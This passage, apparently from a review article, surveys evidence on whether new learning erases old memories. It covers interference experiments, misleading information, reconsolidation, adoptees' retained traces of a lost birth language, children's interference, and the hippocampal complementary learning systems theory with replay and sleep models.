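If people later recall "river" without studying it again, they had only failed to retrieve it earlier. In 1948, Underwood tested people who had learned two lists in quick succession. After five hours, they recalled more of the second list than of the first. After two days, as MacLeod describes, they recalled the two equally well, because they had forgotten some of the second list but none of the first in the meantime. The first list had recovered only relative to the second, since recall of it had not risen.

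A few experiments have found that recall of earlier material rises over time. In 1968, Postman, Stark and Fraser taught people three lists with the same cues and tested them for all the answers after either 2 or 20 minutes. Those tested after 20 minutes recalled more of the first list and less of the third. In 1995, Mark Wheeler reported that recall could improve over time without repeated testing, so practice on earlier tests cannot be the only cause. But Koppenaal had found no recovery in 1963 when he asked for both answers, and Postman and colleagues concluded after reviewing the evidence that recovery happens only under particular conditions.

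Mensink and Raaijmakers explain recovery by a gradual change in context, which can include the room or a person's mood. Just after the second list, the context still resembles the one in which people learned it, so C memories have an advantage. As the context changes, that advantage fades and B memories become easier to recall. At the same time, ordinary forgetting makes both sets harder to recall. In some simulations of their model, recall of the first list falls slightly before it rises, so an experimenter who tests at only two points could miss the recovery. If ordinary forgetting is fast enough, recall of the first list doesn't rise.

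Delprato had people learn eight pairs and then practise a second list for 14 trials. Some then tried repeatedly to recall the first list for about seven minutes, without feedback, while others spent the same time on an unrelated task. When everyone later wrote down the answers from both lists, those who had kept trying to recall the first list remembered more of it. The delay alone made no difference.

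People who had never learned a second list gained nothing from the extra attempts, so the benefit was specific to words that interference had made hard to recall. At least some of those words must still have been in memory, though the experiment cannot show that all of them were.

The best-known savings experiments, by Thomas Nelson in 1971 and later by Groninger and Groninger, tested pairs that people had forgotten over weeks, not pairs that a second list had displaced. They therefore don't show how much of the old memory survives when someone learns a new answer to the same cue.

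Bäuml (1996) notes that much of the research on retroactive interference concerns whether forgetting results from storage loss or failed retrieval. Most of the evidence favours retrieval failure as the main cause, but Earhard (1976) and Reynolds (1977) reported signs that new learning can also cause loss from storage. A mixture of the two would fit both the recovery of some words and the poor scores on McGovern's matching test.

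### Does misleading information overwrite a memory?

Elizabeth Loftus made a stronger claim about the loss of stored memories. In an experiment she published with Miller and Burns in 1978, people watched slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. Some saw the car at a stop sign and others at a yield sign. Some were later asked a question that mentioned the wrong sign in passing. When people then had to choose between the two signs, those who had been asked the misleading question were more likely to choose the wrong one. Loftus and colleagues concluded that the new information had become part of the memory of the accident and altered it.

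Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza challenged this conclusion four years before McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic interference in networks. They pointed out that the misleading question could lower scores without affecting anyone's memory of the slides. Suppose that 40% of people remember the sign, whether or not they are misled. Without a misleading question, the other 60% guess and half of them are right, so the score is 70%. In the misled group, people who don't remember the sign have a reason to choose the one mentioned in the question. If they all choose it, the score is 40%, even though nobody has lost a memory.

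McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test in 1985. People chose between the original item and a new one that the misleading information had not mentioned. Those who could not remember the original now had no reason to prefer the wrong answer, so both groups in the example should score 70%. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no evidence that misleading information had impaired memory for the original item. MacLeod attributes the earlier result to source confusion, in which people remember both items but mix up what they saw with what they learned afterwards.

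This reply removes the main evidence that the original memory had disappeared. But the revised test is not very sensitive to smaller losses. If misleading information erased half of the memories in the example, 20% of people would still remember the sign and the other 80% would guess. The score would fall only from 70% to 60%, a drop that a small experiment could easily miss.

### Can people rewrite a memory by recalling it?

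A more recent theory holds that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a while, until the brain stores it again in a process called reconsolidation. New learning during this period might change the old memory. In 2007, Almut Hupbach and colleagues reported an experiment in which people learned a set of objects and, on a later day, a second set. Some received a reminder of the first session before learning the second set. When these people later tried to recall the first set, they tended to include objects from the second.

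These wrong inclusions, called intrusions, are memory errors but not losses. In *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis*, Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2019) note that the reminder mainly produced intrusions and did not make people forget the first set. They argue that new information joins a reactivated memory without replacing what was there.

*Reminder-dependent alterations in long-term declarative memory expression* (Tay, Bolt and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with pictures of everyday objects. The researchers divided 30 students into three groups: one received a reminder before learning the second list, one learned the second list without a reminder, and one learned only the first list. The reminded students had far more intrusions than the other two groups, but all three groups recalled similar numbers of pictures from the first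 list. Students with more intrusions did not recall significantly fewer of those pictures. Eighteen students returned eight weeks later, and the groups still did not differ in correct recall of the first list.

The intrusions may have occurred without any change to the original memory. The reminded students learned both lists in the same room with the same experimenter, and took the final test there. The students who weren't reminded learned the second list in another building with a different experimenter. The shared setting could have brought pictures from both lists to mind and made it harder to tell them apart, as context does in Mensink and Raaijmakers' model.

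Even the intrusions have been hard to reproduce. In 2017, Klingmüller and colleagues failed to replicate Hupbach's experiment. A year earlier, Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks reported that they could not replicate other findings about reconsolidation in people. However, Tay and colleagues cite experiments by Forcato and colleagues in which learning new pairs after a reminder reduced recall of the old pairs without causing intrusions. They also cite a 2016 meta-analysis that supported reconsolidation in human declarative memory overall, but it pooled studies of new learning with studies of other interventions.

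Tay and colleagues then tried a different kind of interference, the video game Tetris. In an online experiment, people learned a list of pictures and returned a day or two later, when some played the game. Playing it after a reminder reduced later recall of the pictures. A similar experiment with Swahili vocabulary found no loss. The picture result is closer to rewriting than intrusions are, because people recalled less of what they had first learned. But they took only a recall test, so the missing pictures may still have been in memory.

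## When do healthy people come closest to losing earlier knowledge altogether?

Laboratory experiments on interference usually last minutes or weeks, but Harry Bahrick wanted to know how much people remember over most of a lifetime. For *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), he tested the Spanish vocabulary, grammar and reading of 733 people who had learned the language at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had used it so little since then that practice made no measurable difference to their scores.

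Former Spanish students' knowledge of the language declined exponentially for the first three to six years, then stayed level for up to 30 years before a final decline. They could still access a large part of what they had learned after 50 years, and Bahrick called this lasting part the "permastore". People kept more if they had taken more Spanish and earned better grades. Individual pieces of knowledge seemed to last either less than six years or more than 25.

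The late decline may be due to old age, as Conway, Cohen and Stanhope suggest for a similar drop in memory for names and faces that appeared when people were in their late sixties. Bahrick also tested each person only once, so the curve comes from comparing different people, with a statistical adjustment for how much Spanish they had studied.

Even arbitrary word sequences may leave a trace for decades. Maxcey and colleagues asked one of their co-authors, Richard Atkinson, to relearn adjectives from lists he had memorised for his doctoral research 67 years earlier. Over 15 trials, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words when they were in their original order and 1.6 when the order was scrambled. He did not realise that the words came from his dissertation. The study tested only one man on two short lists, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

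Bahrick concluded that ordinary interference did not seem to affect the permastore. But the former Spanish students he tested had mostly stopped using the language without learning anything that contradicted it. Someone who learned at school that "perro" means "dog" rarely has to learn a different Spanish word for the same animal. The students' results are a good baseline for forgetting through disuse, but a harder test of interference would require new learning that competes directly with the old.

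### A first language that disappears

When a French family adopts a child from abroad who has heard only Korean, the child has to learn a French name for everything that had a Korean one. Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) explain in *Early development of abstract language knowledge* that adoptees who could already speak start to forget words within months. By adulthood, the adoptees report no memory of the language.

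In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues looked for remnants of Korean in adults whom French families had adopted between the ages of three and about eight. These people must once have spoken Korean. *Early childhood language memory in the speech perception of international adoptees* (Oh, Au and Jun, 2010) reports that, in that study and a follow-up, the adoptees were no better than French speakers who had never known Korean at picking out Korean sentences, recognising Korean words or distinguishing Korean speech sounds. Their brain activity while they listened to Korean also looked like that of other French speakers, and it was no different from their own brain activity while they listened to Polish.

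Pallier and colleagues saw this as a total loss of the first language, which allowed the brain's language network to reset and learn French as a native language. If they were right, this would be the best natural example of erasure in healthy people, but Hyltenstam and colleagues later challenged their interpretation.

Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, found a trace that Pallier's tests had not. They scanned children and teenagers whom French-speaking families had adopted from China at about age one. The adoptees spoke only French and had gone without Chinese for an average of 12.6 years. During the scan, they had to tell apart Chinese tones, the changes in pitch that distinguish one word from another. Their brain activity matched that of people who spoke both Chinese and French, who used a region on the left side of the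 brain for this task. People who had only ever known French used a region on the right.

The result suggests that the adoptees' brains still treated the tones as language, but it does not mean that the adoptees could have understood a Chinese word.

Adults can show a similar trace without paying attention to the sounds. Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, tested 19 adoptees who had moved from China to Sweden at an average age of 18 months. They watched a silent comedy while a syllable played repeatedly, occasionally with a different tone or vowel. Their brains responded more strongly to the tone change than to the vowel change. Chinese speakers showed the same pattern, while Swedish speakers responded about equally to both. The difference between the two responses was larger in the adoptees than in the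 Swedish speakers, but smaller than in the Chinese speakers.

The adoptees also showed extra activity in a brain rhythm that Norrman and colleagues associate with inhibition. The researchers argue that the brain suppresses the old sound categories instead of forgetting or replacing them. The rhythm is indirect evidence of suppression, and the stronger response to tones is better evidence that some earlier knowledge survived.

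Studies have also found traces of the birth language in speech and brain structure. *First language interference without bilingualism*, a study of Chinese adoptees who spoke only Swedish, reports that their early experience still influenced how they pronounced Swedish vowels. This looks like proactive interference from a language they could not remember. Petrova (2026), in *The hidden architecture of forgotten first languages in the human brain*, describes a study in which the brain structure of adult adoptees resembled that of native speakers of their birth language.

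### Faster relearning, but of what?

A savings test can show whether such traces are of any use. Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, trained 29 Dutch adults born in Korea and 29 matched Dutch controls to distinguish three Korean consonants. All three sound roughly like "t", and Dutch has no equivalent distinction. The participants practised over 10 to 12 days, with feedback after each answer. The supplementary results from Choi and colleagues give the percentage of correct answers on the trained consonants, where guessing would give about 33%:

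| Group | Before training | Midway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoptees | 38.5% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| Dutch controls | 38.3% | 43.7% | 49.7% |

The adoptees showed no sign of retained knowledge on the initial test, but halfway through training they were almost seven percentage points ahead of the controls. By the end, the controls had partly caught up, and both groups were still far below native Korean speakers, who averaged 96%.

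The adoptees' advantage extended to consonants they had not practised. Midway through training, they identified 46.7% of the "k" sounds correctly, compared with 38.4% for the controls. In their companion study, Choi and colleagues found that the adoptees' pronunciation also improved more than the controls', although the training involved only listening.

The Korean adoptees' advantage with Korean consonants seems to be a saving from early exposure to Korean, rather than a general improvement in learning sounds that comes from changing languages early in life. *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure to more than one language* tested for a general improvement by teaching Korean adoptees and Dutch controls a Japanese sound distinction that was new to both. The two groups did equally well before, during and after training.

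About half of Choi's adoptees left Korea at three to five months old, before they could speak, and the rest left at 17 months or later. Both groups had the same advantage, so what they kept did not depend on having learned to say Korean words.

These savings are weak evidence about declarative memory, because knowing how a language divides up its sounds is a perceptual skill, unlike knowing that a particular word means "bath". After the main experiments, Choi and colleagues tested the participants on ten words that Korean babies commonly understand, with three possible translations for each. The adoptees got 46% right and the controls 48%. Both groups beat chance, perhaps because some of the words sound like what they mean. The adoptees showed no sign of remembering any vocabulary, but the researchers did not teach the words again to see whether the adoptees would learn them faster than the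 controls.

### Why the tests disagree

The adoptees in Pallier's study left Korea later than most of those in the other studies, so they had far more language to lose. Their age makes the conflict between the studies harder to explain, because a child adopted at eight should have kept at least as much as one adopted at four months.

Oh and colleagues suggest that relearning made the difference. They tested 12 adoptees and 13 other students in the second week of a university Korean course. The adoptees correctly identified 85% of one type of consonant, against 70% for the other students, and 85% of a second type, against 74%. They had no advantage with a third type or in overall accuracy. The classes might have made old knowledge accessible again, but the researchers had not tested anyone before the course began, so the adoptees could already have been ahead.

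Choi's results make this explanation more convincing because they include a test before training. They also suggest that researchers can test adoptees too late to detect an advantage. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* mentions a study in which adoptees who had studied Korean for about two years were no better than their classmates at hearing its sounds. If early exposure mainly speeds up the first stages of learning, other students will eventually catch up.

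But relearning is not always necessary to detect a trace of the first language. Norrman's adoptees had no practice with Chinese sounds before the experiment, and they still responded to the tones. Their results may differ from Pallier's because Norrman's study measured an automatic response to a small change in sound, while Pallier's team scanned people listening to whole sentences. Pierce's team also tested tones, using a task that required attention to them. A person could have lost the words and grammar needed to follow a sentence but kept some sensitivity to its sounds.

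These differences could reconcile the findings without either side being wrong. Pallier's tests show how completely people can lose the use of a language, and the later studies show that this can happen without the brain erasing everything it learned. The experiments do not settle whether memories of vocabulary, the part of a language most like a list of word pairs, are gone or just very hard to reach.

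### Disuse and replacement

Researchers also don't know how much of the loss comes from learning the new language, because adoptees stop hearing their first language at the same time as they start learning another. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare adoptees with children who stopped hearing one language and did not learn a second, which is not possible.

Learning a new language does not necessarily displace the first in people who keep using it. Bahrick, Hall and colleagues tested 801 Cuban and Mexican immigrants for *Fifty Years of Language Maintenance and Language Dominance in Bilingual Hispanic Immigrants* (1994) and found no evidence that they had lost Spanish during 50 years in the United States. Many had presumably continued to speak it.

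The bilinguals in Pierce's study are a closer match for the adoptees. *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* describes the same 21 adoptees, 12 bilinguals and 10 people who spoke only French. The bilinguals had started learning French at an average age of 17 months, not much later than the adoptees. They still spoke Chinese, so learning French was evidently not enough to make a child lose it.

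Disuse could explain the loss, but so could interference from French, since the artificial networks lost old material only while learning something new. The adoptees were exposed to Chinese and then to French, much like a network trained in separate blocks. The bilingual children kept hearing Chinese as they learned French, which is closer to interleaved training. This continued exposure could have protected their Chinese by preventing disuse, by counteracting interference from French, or both.

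Norrman and colleagues looked for competition between the languages by checking whether adoptees with stronger responses to Chinese tones had weaker responses to Swedish vowels. If anything, adoptees who responded strongly to one tended to respond strongly to the other. This does not support the idea that the brain must clear away one set of sounds to make room for another, but it is weak evidence against competition because some people's brains may respond more strongly to any change in sound.

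The adoptees' loss is severe and, for some children, quick, but it therefore still falls short of catastrophic interference. No control group can show whether new learning caused it, and the faster relearning shows that the adoptees kept some knowledge of at least the speech sounds.

### Infants and young children

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control what children learn and when. Denis Mareschal, Paul Quinn and Robert French did this in 2002 to test a prediction from an artificial network. Babies tend to look longer at things that seem new to them. After seeing a series of cats, three- to four-month-olds look longer at a dog, which suggests that they have formed a category of cats that excludes dogs. After a series of dogs, however, a cat does not seem new to them.

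A network trained to reproduce the animals' features showed the same asymmetry. The dogs in the pictures varied more than the cats, and most of the cats fell within the range of the dogs. A network that had learned the dogs could therefore reproduce the cats quite well and needed only small corrections to learn them, whereas one that had learned the cats made larger errors on the dogs and had to change more. The model predicted that learning dogs would disrupt an earlier category of cats much more than learning cats would disrupt an earlier category of dogs.

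The model predicted which order would cause interference before the researchers tested it, and the babies behaved as predicted. This is unusually close agreement between a network and people. But the experiment concerned visual memory over a short session, and babies cannot report what they remember, so the change in where they looked does not show whether they had lost the original category for good.

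Kevin Darby and Vladimir Sloutsky reported a more severe loss in *The Cost of Learning* (2015). Preschool children and adults learned associations in three phases. Some items appeared in only one phase, while others returned in a later phase as part of a different association. Both age groups showed interference, but only for the repeated items. Earlier learning made new learning harder to about the same degree in children and adults. New learning harmed children's earlier memories much more than adults', and Darby and Sloutsky described the children's retroactive interference as reaching "catastrophic-like" levels.

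Tiredness and the passage of time are unlikely to explain the children's forgetting, because they would have affected unique items as well as repeated ones. The comparison between the two kinds of item also shows that the children's memory had not failed in general. Adults also showed retroactive interference. They showed more of it when Darby and Sloutsky made the phases more alike, and less if they had learned the repeated associations better.

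Darby and Sloutsky's follow-up from the same year, *When Delays Improve Memory*, makes erasure an unlikely explanation. Young children showed severe interference when tested immediately, but waiting two days reduced it and improved their memory. At least part of the loss must have been a temporary failure of retrieval, so the loss does not meet the third criterion for catastrophic interference.

Giving one object two names does not always have this effect. In *Where's the Advantage?*, Bredemann and Vlach (2021) showed preschoolers new objects and asked them to work out which one an invented word named. Each object then received a second invented name. After five minutes, the children remembered the first names no better than the second, even though they had matched the first names to the objects more reliably. A further experiment with 85 preschoolers gave evidence that interference between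 the names did not cause the forgetting. The children had met each name only briefly and without feedback, so they may have learned too little for interference to damage.

### New places on an old map

Woodbury, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Related memories exhibit interference during learning in adults but later retrieval in children*, made sure that everyone had learned the original material well. They tested 161 children, mostly aged six to nine, and 59 adults on a card game in which players had to remember which card hid each picture. Children learned two maps of eight cards and adults two maps of 12, until they had found every picture on the first try twice in a row.

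The researchers then added new cards to one of the maps, with the old ones visible but greyed out. Players also learned the same number of new cards on an unfamiliar map. Finally, the players took a surprise test on both original maps, and the one without new cards served as the control.

Adults learned the new cards more slowly on the familiar map than on the unfamiliar one, while children learned them equally fast on both. On the final test, adults remembered the two original maps about equally well, but children did worse on the one to which the researchers had added cards.

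Averaged over both maps, children got 83% of the original locations right and adults 92%. A child would find one picture in eight by guessing, so these scores are far from a total loss. The 83% includes the control map, so the added cards did not cause all the errors. By a rough calculation from the statistical model, the new cards lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, or a little over half a card out of eight.

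This milder result is consistent with Darby and Sloutsky's, because nothing the children learned in the second phase made their original answers wrong. The new cards shared a background and a map with the old ones but showed different pictures in different places.

Woodbury and colleagues suggest that adults think of the old map while learning the new cards, which slows them down but could help them keep the two sets apart later. Children may do this less often and face the confusion only at the test. If this were the whole explanation, people who experienced more interference while learning should have shown less at the test, but the researchers found no such relationship in either age group. The adults' scores were also so close to perfect that a small loss could have gone undetected.

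### Is an immature hippocampus to blame?

Children might be more vulnerable because the hippocampus is still developing. If it normally protects older knowledge from new learning, an immature one should offer less protection. Woodbury and colleagues mention this possibility, but also the prefrontal cortex, which helps people search their memories and choose between competing answers. They measured neither, so their results are consistent with the hippocampal explanation but don't favor it over the alternatives.

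If the hippocampus were responsible, younger children should probably have shown more interference than older ones. Woodbury and colleagues found no reliable difference, but they tested few children under six or over nine and could easily have missed one.

The children's recovery after two days in Darby and Sloutsky's follow-up also suggests that they had trouble retrieving what they had learned earlier. An immature hippocampus could still contribute by storing the experiences in a way that makes them easy to confuse. But the recovery would also make sense if the children had stored the experiences separately and could not select the right one.

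The adoptees are evidence against the broader idea that an immature brain overwrites what it learns. Those who left Korea at three to five months old had a very immature hippocampus, yet they still had an advantage with Korean consonants after decades of speaking Dutch. Learning speech sounds may depend much less on the hippocampus than learning words or facts does, so the adoptees' results do not rule out a role for the hippocampus in the children's experiments. A better test would train children to the same initial level, measure the development of both brain regions, and see which predicted later interference.

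Experiments with rats suggest that even a healthy adult hippocampus may not guarantee savings. By the late 1990s, researchers had taught rats to press a lever for food that became available after 40 seconds, then changed the interval to 8 seconds and finally back to 40. The rats adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first, with no apparent savings from their original training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly, even after a period with only the 40-second interval. This looks very much like the difference between blocked and interleaved training in a network. But moving from 8 seconds to 40 may be harder than moving from 40 to 8, so equal speeds do not prove that the rats had lost their earlier learning. A fair comparison would include rats that learned the 8-second interval first and had no experience of the 40-second one.

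## How might the hippocampus protect earlier knowledge?

The brain may avoid catastrophic interference by storing new experiences apart from the knowledge they could overwrite. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) developed this idea into the complementary learning systems theory in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They proposed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and holds most of a person's general knowledge, while the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, such as meeting someone and hearing her name. The hippocampus later reactivates these experiences many times, and the cortex learns a little from each repetition.

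David Marr had proposed parts of this around 1970. McClelland and colleagues added an explanation of why a brain would work this way. If the cortex ends up storing everything, a second store looks like a detour, and the transfer seems to take 15 years or more in some people. They argued from the behaviour of artificial networks that the detour is necessary:

1. The cortex stores knowledge in overlapping codes, so related things activate many of the same neurons. This lets people apply what they know about robins to a bird they have never seen before.
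2. Fast learning in overlapping codes overwrites what the codes already hold.
3. The cortex therefore has to learn slowly, with new material mixed in with old.
4. People also need to learn some things at once. In an example from Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, someone who meets a lion at a watering hole should not need a second meeting to learn to avoid the place. So the brain needs another system that learns fast, keeps its memories apart and can teach the cortex.

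### Why slow learning also needs mixing

A single connection is enough to illustrate the third step. Suppose it holds an estimate of the proportion of birds that can fly. Each time the learner sees a bird, the estimate moves a fraction *ε* of the way towards 1 if the bird flies and towards 0 if it does not:

new estimate = old estimate + *ε* × (observation − old estimate)

If the estimate is 0.9 and the next bird is a penguin, a fast learner with *ε* = 0.5 lowers its estimate to 0.45, while a slow learner with *ε* = 0.01 lowers it only to 0.891. The slow learner in effect averages over many more birds, so one unusual bird has little effect on its estimate.

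A low learning rate is not enough, however. The cortex also needs a representative mixture of experiences. After 100 penguins in a row, the slow learner's estimate falls to 0.33. If the same penguins had been scattered among 900 flying birds, it would have stayed close to 0.9.

A second reason for slow learning, according to McClelland and colleagues, is that the best value for one connection in a network with several layers depends on the values of the others. Large changes to many connections at once can undo one another, so the network has to adjust them in small steps and revisit the same examples repeatedly.

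### Teaching a network about penguins

To show what could be lost, they used a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about plants and animals. Given a thing and a relation, such as "robin can", it had to switch on all the correct endings, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". At first, its internal codes followed no sensible pattern, and the code for an oak resembled that for a canary. After 200 passes through the facts, the network had separated plants from animals. After 500, it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish.

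The network then learned that a sparrow is a bird, in training that mixed this fact with the old ones. It gave the sparrow a code similar to those for the robin and the canary. Because these codes overlapped, it could answer other questions about sparrows without any training on them.

The penguin was a harder case because it is a bird that swims and cannot fly. Focused training used only the new fact about what penguins can do, while interleaved training mixed that fact with everything the network had learned before. Both used the same learning rate.

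The network learned about penguins faster with focused training, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish swim, but its answers about other birds got much worse. With interleaved training, the network needed more presentations to learn about penguins but showed only a hint of interference. McClelland (1996), in *Role of the Hippocampus In Learning and Memory*, adds that even this small effect shrank as interleaved training continued.

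The damage from focused training was less severe than in McCloskey and Cohen's simulation and mainly affected answers that conflicted with the new fact. The two kinds of training also differed in content as well as order, because only the interleaved network kept practising the old facts. A brain has no complete list of old facts to practise, so it would have to get them from everyday life or from its own memory.

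### Keeping similar experiences apart

To learn about penguins in one go, the hippocampus needs some protection of its own. In the theory, this comes from pattern separation, which gives similar experiences distinct neural codes. One way to do this is with sparse codes, in which each experience activates only a small share of the neurons.

Suppose a memory system has *N* units and each experience activates *k* of them at random. Each unit activated by one experience has a *k*/*N* chance of also being activated by another, so two experiences share *k*²/*N* active units on average. The table shows the result for 1,000 units. The last column shows how much would remain of an old answer that started at 1, according to the one-unit network's formula, 1 − *s* − *s*², where *s* is the proportion shared.

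| Active units per code | Units shared on average | Proportion shared | Old answer after a conflicting lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.76 |
| 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.61 |

Kumaran and colleagues give 1% as an example of sparse coding and 20% as an example of dense coding. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, note that areas of the hippocampus have much sparser activity than the cortex.

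Real experiences are not random, though. Two breakfasts in the same kitchen share most of their features, so a system that copied those features would produce codes with a large overlap. McClelland and colleagues suggest that neurons in the hippocampus respond instead to particular combinations of features. Suppose the two breakfasts share 80% of their features and a neuron fires only when five particular features are all present. If it fired at the first breakfast, the chance that it will fire at the second is about 0.8⁵, or 33%. For a neuron that needs ten features, the chance is about 11%. Real neurons are not so strict, but the example shows how very similar inputs can produce rather different codes.

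Much of this separation is thought to happen in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that feeds into another part, CA3. Connections in CA3 then link the pieces of an experience, so that one piece can bring back the rest. Seeing the watering hole, for example, can bring back the memory of the lion. This is called pattern completion.

Separate codes don't capture what all those breakfasts have in common. They also don't prevent every kind of interference. Even if "lantern–river" and "lantern–cousin" have entirely different codes in the hippocampus, the cue "lantern" may bring back the wrong one. The theory is therefore compatible with the large but mostly recoverable losses that healthy people show in A–B, A–C experiments.

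### Evidence for pattern separation

Recordings from rats support part of this account. As rats ran through an eight-armed maze, a typical neuron in CA3 fired in a much more specific place than a typical neuron in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with most of its input. The hippocampus also had a smaller share of its neurons active at any one time than the entorhinal cortex did.

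In people, researchers mostly have to rely on brain scans. In 2008, Arnold Bakker and colleagues scanned people while they looked at pictures of everyday objects. Some pictures appeared twice, and others returned in a slightly different version. The region containing CA3 and the dentate gyrus responded to a slightly different version much as it did to a new picture, while the neighbouring area CA1 responded more as it did to a repeated one.

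This is what pattern separation predicts, but each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so a strong response could come from a new set of neurons or from the same ones reacting to a change. Cheng (2013), in *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory*, also points out that the scans could not distinguish CA3 from the dentate gyrus, which have different roles in the theory. More importantly, the experiment did not test whether separation protects earlier memories. To test that, researchers would have to check whether people whose codes overlap more also lose more of those memories when they learn something similar.

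Cheng doubts that separation has this protective role. If it did, storing a new memory without a working dentate gyrus should damage similar old ones. In experiments, rodents with a damaged dentate gyrus, or with a receptor there disabled, could not learn new associations that resembled old ones, but trying to learn them did not damage the old associations.

That is a difficulty for the theory, but the test may be weak. An animal that fails to learn may have changed few connections and so had little chance to overwrite anything. A better test would use animals that lack pattern separation but still learn the new association.

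### What recordings show about replay

The brain could supply its own mixture of old and new material through replay, in which patterns of activity from an earlier experience return during rest or sleep. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported recordings of 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the rat hippocampus. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it later slept. They had not done so when it slept before exploring.

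Replay often comes in bursts of about a tenth of a second, known as sharp-wave ripples. Replay seems to matter for memory, because rats learn places less well when experimenters disrupt the ripples during sleep. Kumaran and colleagues cite a similar experiment in mice, in which blocking the output of CA3 after learning reduced the ripples and impaired long-term storage of a fear memory.

There is some evidence of replay in people too. Schönauer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding material-specific memory reprocessing during sleep in humans*, used electrical brain activity recorded during sleep to work out what type of image people had studied beforehand. They found signs that the brain reprocessed the material in both REM (rapid eye movement) and non-REM sleep, but only the strength of reprocessing in slow-wave sleep, the deepest non-REM stage, influenced later memory. *Replay of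 Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex* reports that implanted electrodes recorded learned firing patterns returning during both waking rest and light sleep.

Neither human study shows the hippocampus teaching the cortex, and replay does not always need a hippocampus. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* reports that mice that had learned a skill replayed it in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, through a mechanism that did not involve the hippocampus. The replay predicted how much their performance improved. Researchers also do not usually see replay over the period that long-term storage takes, which *The Engram's Dark Horse*, a review, describes as a major criticism of the theory.

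For replay to work like interleaved training, old memories have to return as well as new ones. *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (*Nature*, 2025) reports that this happens in mice. Chang and Tang, two of the Cornell University researchers behind the study, summarize it in *Window to the soul* (2025). Mice sleep with their eyes open, so the team could measure their pupils, which shrank and widened in a cycle of about a minute during non-REM sleep. Groups of neurons linked to new memories were more active when the pupils were small, and groups linked to older memories were more active when they were large.

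The researchers taught mice over several days which hole in a board hid a sugary reward, and then taught them a new location. When the researchers disrupted the ripples only while the pupils were small, the mice forgot the new location but not the familiar one. In a separate test, disrupting the ripples only while the pupils were large did not affect memory of a newly learned location.

*How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, concludes that the cycle keeps old and new memories separate. This is compatible with interleaving, because an interleaved network also alternates between old and new items. But the experiments showed only that new memories need replay. To show that replay protects old ones, the team would have had to disrupt the ripples when the pupils were large and find that new learning then damaged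 the memory of the familiar location. That memory was also only days old, while the theory has to explain how people keep knowledge for decades.

### What models of sleep add

Simulations can show what replay might do, but not that it happens in a real brain. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (González, Sokolov and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of part of the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The researchers trained five groups of ten neurons to fire in order, A to E, and then trained the same neurons to fire in the opposite order. After 400 seconds of the new training, recall of the first sequence had fallen to the level of an untrained network.

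When simulated deep sleep replaced the new training after 300 seconds, fragments of both sequences returned without outside input, and recall of both improved. Before sleep, many pairs of neurons had strong connections in both directions. Sleep strengthened one direction and weakened the other, reducing the number of these two-way pairs to about 15% of what it had been. Each sequence now had its own set of connections. Interleaved training had a similar but smaller effect.

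In this model, sleep could repair a damaged memory only if it began before the new training had completely erased that memory. The model has no hippocampus, so if the real cortex works the same way, it may be able to protect old knowledge to some extent by itself, which could help people with amnesia.

Sleep might reduce overlap in other ways too. *Cholinergic modulation of neural networks supports sequential and complementary roles* (Satchell, Butel-Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which non-REM sleep recruited more neurons into each memory. REM sleep then removed the weakly connected ones, which reduced the overlap between memories. The order mattered, because starting with REM sleep recruited no new neurons. The researchers also analysed recordings from mice, in which connections between neurons generally looked weaker in REM sleep than in non-REM sleep. This difference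 was smaller after the mice had learned to fear a place. The recordings fit the model, but they do not show that REM sleep separated any memories.

If the brain replayed its strongest memories most often, they would grow stronger still and crowd out the rest. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, avoid this in their model by making replay less likely to start with well-practised material. This leaves room to replay material that was presented less often. They predict that the brain must have a mechanism of this kind but do not identify it.

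Replay can also cause forgetting. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026), a large language model represents the cortex and learns from memories replayed by a simulated hippocampus. The simulated hippocampus stores the gist of each event and any details that the cortex would not have predicted. Learning from newer memories interfered with older ones, and the language model's versions of events shifted towards what it would already have predicted. Training the cortex gradually therefore does not protect old memories unless they are also rehearsed enough.

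### Can the cortex learn fast?

In its original form, the theory implied that new facts always take a long time to reach the cortex. Dorothy Tse and colleagues challenged this in 2007 after spending weeks teaching rats which flavour of food went with which of six places in an arena. The rats then learned two new pairs in a single session. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged two days later still remembered the new pairs, while those damaged three hours after learning forgot them. The rats had evidently needed the hippocampus at first, but for two days at most rather than weeks.

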